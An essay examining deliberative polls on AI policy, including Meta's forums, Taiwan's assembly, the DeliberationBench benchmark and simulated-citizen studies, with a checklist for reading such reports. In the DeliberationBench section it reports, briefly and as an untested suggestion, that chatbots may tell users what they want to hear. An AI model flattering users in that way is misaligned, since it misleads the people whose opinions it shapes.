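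Chang and colleagues also check what they call attitudinal representativeness, by comparing the participants' first ratings with the control group's. This is really a test of whether the control group was suitable, because everyone in both groups had volunteered for the forum. If chatbot enthusiasts had been twice as likely as other people to volunteer, both groups would have contained too many of them, and the check would still have found a good match.

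Testing the claim would mean comparing the participants with the 10,868 people, two thirds of those surveyed, who weren't interested in taking part. YouGov's baseline survey, in which all 16,344 people said whether they were interested, almost certainly included the policy questions. Chang and colleagues write that the control group completed only two surveys, one of them after the forum, so the controls' first ratings must come from the baseline survey. It is less clear whether YouGov put the policy questions to everyone or only to people who had said they were interested.

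No published analysis appears to use policy answers from people who said they were not interested in taking part. Chang and colleagues leave them out of their check, and Ciesla mentions only participants and controls in an abstract on participation in the forum. If those answers exist, researchers could test for a difference with little work by weighting the interested and uninterested groups to the same age, gender and education totals and comparing their ratings.

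If uninterested people rated a proposal one point lower on average than volunteers did, the volunteers' average would be about 0.67 points above that of everyone surveyed, a difference as large as most of the significant effects that Chang and colleagues attribute to the forum. If the two groups gave similar ratings, the claim would be much stronger, although it would still cover only people who join YouGov's panels. Asking people at randomly sampled addresses a few of the same questions would help test whether it also holds outside those panels.

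Until someone publishes such a comparison, the 2023 results describe what interested YouGov panelists thought after a weekend of discussion. They may also describe what the public would think, but Chang and colleagues have not shown this.

### The case for taking the results seriously

Every way of consulting the public is imperfect, but a forum of this kind compares well with most. An open consultation has no targets for age or sex, no limit on how many members of one campaign can reply, and usually no record of who stayed away. For example, people in technology and design dominated Taiwan's volunteer workshops in 2023. Meta's forum at least included hundreds of people over 54 and hundreds who had never used a chatbot.

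The samples were also large for a deliberation. With about 400 people in a country, the margin of error for a percentage is roughly five points, small enough to detect a clear majority. A citizens' assembly of 40 people would have a margin of about 15 points. A larger sample also lets researchers compare groups within it, but it does not reduce the bias from who volunteers.

One such comparison supports Stanford's case. Chatbot users were probably overrepresented, but Chang and colleagues report that users' and non-users' opinions generally moved in the same direction, and that gaps between the two groups usually narrowed during the forum. If so, having too many users distorted the final opinions less than the initial ones. This is the right kind of evidence for the claim about considered opinion, although people who refuse to take part may differ from participants in ways unrelated to chatbot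 use.

Fishkin mainly argues that an ordinary poll can reach a better sample and still record answers people have barely considered. A company deciding how a chatbot should behave may reasonably want to know what people think once they have heard the main objections, even if the sample is somewhat worse.

### Why should anyone else defer to the participants?

Even if the participants in a deliberation perfectly represented the public, other people would still need a reason to accept the result. The philosopher Cristina Lafont, in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), argues that citizens who did not deliberate have no good reason to defer to those who did. Participants may resemble the public at the start, but they then hear evidence and arguments that other people don't, and they resemble the public less as their opinions change. Because the public can't vote the participants out or demand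 an explanation from them, accepting their conclusions would be blind deference.

The largest effect in the 2023 forum was among Brazilian participants, whose support for letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user fell from 41.6% to 30.2%. If no participant moved toward support, 73% of the original supporters still held their view after the forum. The result therefore gives a Brazilian who supports the proposal and did not attend little reason to think that deliberating would have changed their mind, and being in the minority doesn't show that they are wrong.

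One reply is that people constantly rely on others who have had more time to study a question. Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren (2012), in *Two Trust-Based Uses of Minipublics in Democratic Systems*, argue that citizens can reasonably trust a mini-public for information, much as they might trust a well-informed friend. Its members are ordinary people with no career or party to protect. Lafont answers that citizens still need to know whether the members share their values, which they can't learn from a majority figure.

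The reply works best when the result is only advice and comes with reasons, because readers can then judge the arguments for themselves. Chang and colleagues concede that their report is mainly quantitative and promise later reports on the arguments participants used. Lafont also does not object to using a mini-public to provoke a wider debate.

The objection is weaker in these cases because neither Meta nor Taiwan asked anyone to obey the participants. It becomes stronger when a sponsor cites the result as public consent. Revel, who works at Meta's AI research laboratory, and Pénigaud point out that a deliberative poll gives a hypothetical public will, not the actual one. They warn against using AI-assisted versions to make binding decisions or to justify political outcomes after the fact.

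### What the lottery leaves to the sponsor

Although a lottery can prevent a sponsor from picking the participants, the sponsor can still choose the subject. Meta selected the four countries for 2023, all with many Meta users, and worked on the design with Stanford and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy. The advisory committee that vetted the briefing materials also supplied many of the experts. The committee's work helps guard against one-sided arguments, but it can't make up for a proposal left off the agenda.

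All three proposals about using past conversations describe the purpose as offering the "best user experience". A separate proposal called for standardized responses that don't rely on user data, so participants could express doubts about personalization in general. But none of the 36 proposals in Chang and colleagues' tables mentions advertising, which is how Meta makes most of its money. Participants who accepted the use of their conversations for better answers might have felt differently about their use for advertising.

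In Taiwan, the organizers set four topics, which Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab lists on its event page. All of them concern how large platforms should use AI, except for the choice between self-regulation and government supervision. Participants' questions for the experts ranged more widely. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs drew ten main concerns from these questions, including how the government would judge whether content is true, and how it could stay neutral when evaluating AI and avoid suppressing free speech. None of the 17 proposals in the ministry's results would limit the government's own powers.

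This part of the bias is fairly easy to reduce. Organizers could let participants add proposals before the second survey, or give an independent body the final say over the list. They could also test the wording by giving two versions of a proposal to random halves of the sample.

### What Meta did with the results

Meta has published very little about what it changed. In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, the company's announcement of the 2023 results, governance director Jennifer Broxmeyer wrote that teams had been "reviewing these findings as they can help plan for future work". The announcement describes the forums as able to inform Meta's long-term approach but doesn't name a product or policy that changed. Meta could have learned from the forums without changing anything, but outsiders have no way to check.

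Broxmeyer's summary is also more favorable than the evidence. Broxmeyer writes that the deliberations increased agreement with using past conversations as long as people are informed. Compared with the control groups, however, support for that proposal rose significantly only in Spain. The effect was 0.05 points in Brazil, zero in the United States and −0.39 in Germany. The summary's key findings do not include the forum's most robust finding, the fall in support for using past conversations without informing people.

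Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, updated in March 2026, presents the forum as a way to get feedback from "Meta's users" but concludes that "the public in these regions" supports a vision for personalized AI. Users and the public are different populations, so a sample can represent both only if their opinions match. The page connects the findings to Meta's plans for "personal superintelligence" but again names no decision that the forum affected.

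Meta has also cited its results to Taiwan's digital ministry. At a meeting in April 2024, Meta's Max Chen said that participants in the 2023 forum shared Taiwanese concerns about misinformation and data privacy, and called these concerns quite universal among democratic countries. Chen added that the argument needed more evidence.

### What Taiwan's government did with the results

That meeting, on April 17, was the Ministry of Digital Affairs' main follow-up to the assembly. Tang asked Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to respond to the participants' demands on labeling, sources and deceptive accounts. The ministry's transcript shows that the companies mostly described work already under way. Google pointed to a YouTube tool, announced the previous December, for disclosing AI-generated content. OpenAI described the provenance data it attaches to generated images and acknowledged that taking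 a screenshot would remove it.

Tang also asked the companies to let the ministry's AI evaluation center test their models before release in Taiwan. OpenAI suggested extending its program for outside researchers. Meta noted that anyone could test its open models, and offered to take the center's standards to its product teams. Google preferred to supply documentation and raised concerns about trade secrets. After Tang explained that the ministry wanted only to access the model through an interface, Google's representative agreed to consult colleagues. Microsoft said it could not comment because it licensed its models from OpenAI.

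The ministry's press release, *The Ministry of Digital Affairs Is Committed to Promoting Trustworthy AI*, is more upbeat. It reports that the participating companies viewed the evaluation positively and that Meta and OpenAI had given preliminary agreement.

The assembly's clearest link to legislation is Taiwan's anti-fraud law. The Cabinet approved the bill on May 9, according to Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content* (2024), and the law took effect on July 31, according to Global Compliance News' *Taiwan* (2024). Online advertising platforms must disclose who placed and paid for an advertisement. Platforms that break the rules can share liability for victims' losses and face fines of up to NT$100 million (about US$3.2 million), according to Baker McKenzie's *Taiwan*. The ministry has since fined Meta over two Facebook advertisements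 that lacked the required information, as it announced in *Ministry of Digital Affairs Imposes Legal Sanctions on Meta*.

One part of the bill closely matches what participants supported. It required advertisements to disclose deepfaked or AI-generated images of people, and 89.7% of participants wanted platforms to make users label AI-generated content. The ministry fairly describes the bill as in line with public expectations, but the match does not show that the assembly caused the bill.

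#### Did participants recommend signed advertisements?

In a later account, Tang says that the assembly's "main recommendation" was to require digital signatures on social media advertisements, so that people know who paid for them. In another version, Tang says that three ideas remained after a final vote, that more than 85% of participants were happy with the bundle and the rest could live with it, and that the bundle then became law.

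The ministry's published results do not support this account. None of the 17 proposals concerns signed advertisements. The closest proposals call for labels or watermarks on AI-generated content, and the ministry also mentions some support for giving each user a unique anonymous digital ID. Liu's summary lists three recommendations, none about signed advertisements. When Tang presented the consensus to the companies in April, digital signatures came up only as one example of how platforms might verify content.

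The ministry also does not report a vote on a bundle of proposals. The 85% may come from the proposal that platforms should bear primary responsibility, which 85.3% supported. But the other 14.7% rated it 5 or lower, and someone who rates a proposal 0 probably doesn't mean that they could live with it.

Participants may well have discussed signed advertisements in their groups, since Tang said four days after the event that they favored digital signatures for advertisements (SayIt, *Conversation with Stanford Graduate Students*, 2024). Without a survey question or a count from the transcripts, though, nobody can tell whether most participants held this view or only a few.

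The order of events is also awkward for Tang's account.

| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 29 | Cabinet approves changes to the electronic signatures law; Tang announces signature checks for investment advertisements |
| March 23 | The assembly meets |
| April 17 | Tang meets the AI companies |
| May | Taiwan amends the electronic signatures law; Cabinet approves the anti-fraud bill |
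| July 31 | The anti-fraud law takes effect |

Tang announced the policy more than three weeks before anyone deliberated. According to the Taipei Times, the ministry planned to verify digital signatures before accounts could publish investment advertisements on Facebook, Google or Line. Tang has described the process as going "from broad listening to law in two months". That timing fits the amended signatures law but not the anti-fraud law, which took four months. The Cabinet had also approved the signatures amendments before the assembly.

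The final rules don't require a signature on every advertisement. The ministry's *網路廣告平臺業者驗證身分技術方式及詐欺防制計畫透明度報告格式內容* gives platforms several options for checking advertisers' identities, including a digital signature certificate, a one-time password, a bank account check, a video call and an in-person check of identity documents.

Tang also says, citing official sources, that deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94% during 2025. If so, Taiwan's policy may have been a great success, but the credit would belong to the rules and their enforcement. The published record suggests that the assembly gave some public backing to a policy the government was already pursuing.

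### Deliberative Polls as a standard for AI influence

Recruitment now matters beyond the event itself because researchers have begun to use opinion changes from these polls to evaluate AI models. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) is an attempt to distinguish beneficial influence on people's opinions from manipulation. People who disagree about which opinions a chatbot should encourage might still agree that a balanced deliberation is a fair way to change minds. A model that influences opinions much as a deliberation does would then be less worrying than one that pushes people in other directions.

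The benchmark takes 65 proposals from four American Deliberative Polls held between 2019 and 2023. About half come from Meta's 2023 forum. The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans through Prolific, a platform for finding research participants, and randomly assigned each a topic and one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout. Three quarters discussed the assigned topic with the model, while a control group talked to it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals before and after the conversation. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

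On average, the conversations moved opinions in a similar way to the polls. The association was statistically significant both for the Meta proposals (p = 0.01) and for those from the other three polls (p = 0.02). People who had talked about travel showed no such association, so using a chatbot doesn't explain it by itself. The six models had very similar effects. But opinions spread out slightly after the conversations, while in the polls they had moved closer together. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may tell users what they want to hear, but they did not test this.

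They acknowledge that experts have to choose what goes into a poll's briefing materials, that all the data are American, and that opinions about AI may change too quickly for old polls to stay useful. A model could also give better information than the poll did and get a lower score for it.

Hewitt and colleagues describe a Deliberative Poll as starting with a random, representative sample, but Meta's American participants came from an opt-in panel. If people who volunteer for a weekend forum respond to arguments differently from other people, the benchmark measures resemblance to those volunteers. The benchmark also appears to use the participants' raw before-and-after changes, although most of the significant American changes in Meta's forum were no longer significant after the control group's changes were subtracted. Using the adjusted figures would better isolate the forum's effect, but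 they would be noisier.

Meta also has a conflict of interest, apparently an unintended one, because it sponsored the forum, helped design it, and makes Llama, one of the models that the benchmark evaluates. The early results don't suggest that this helped Llama, since the models performed alike. But a developer whose forum becomes part of a test has some influence over what the test covers.

### Simulated citizens are not a substitute

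An organizer who has difficulty recruiting real people might simulate them instead. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, the study of South Korea's nuclear reactor poll, shows that the results can be far off. Its agents ran on six language models and were given each real respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party.

Among the real participants who took a side, 57.0% initially wanted to resume construction. The simulated figure ranged from 29% to 89%, depending on the model. Support among the real participants rose to 59.3% after they studied the issue and was 59.2% after three days of deliberation. All six simulations instead ended with a majority for stopping construction.

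The agents' opinions also shifted without any discussion between them. When each agent saw only its own earlier statements, the final results differed from those of the simulated debates by at most nine percentage points. The models could also output the real outcome when the researchers asked for it directly, so a lack of that information doesn't explain the failure.

A separate part of the study shows that a demographically balanced group can still misrepresent public opinion. The researchers created 640 simulated Koreans, balanced by age, sex, education and region, and asked them eight policy questions from national surveys. Within demographic groups, their answers differed from real Koreans' by 29 percentage points on average. When the real survey showed one group more favorable than another, the simulation matched the direction in only 49 of 110 comparisons. Human volunteers are unlikely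 to differ from the public nearly this much, but demographic matching alone can't rule it out.

### A checklist for reading a deliberation report

1. Find the sampling frame. Who could never have received an invitation?
2. Look for the number of people contacted, and work out what share of them finished.
3. Check the traits that organizers did not match, especially education, use of the technology and trust in the sponsor.
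4. See whether people who declined to take part answered any of the opinion questions.
5. If the sponsor credits deliberation with a change, subtract the control group's change. If there was no control group, treat the cause as unproven.
6. Ask who wrote the proposals and which obvious option is missing.
7. Match each headline to a survey question, with its exact wording and percentage.
8. Compare dates. A policy that the sponsor announced before the event did not come from the participants.
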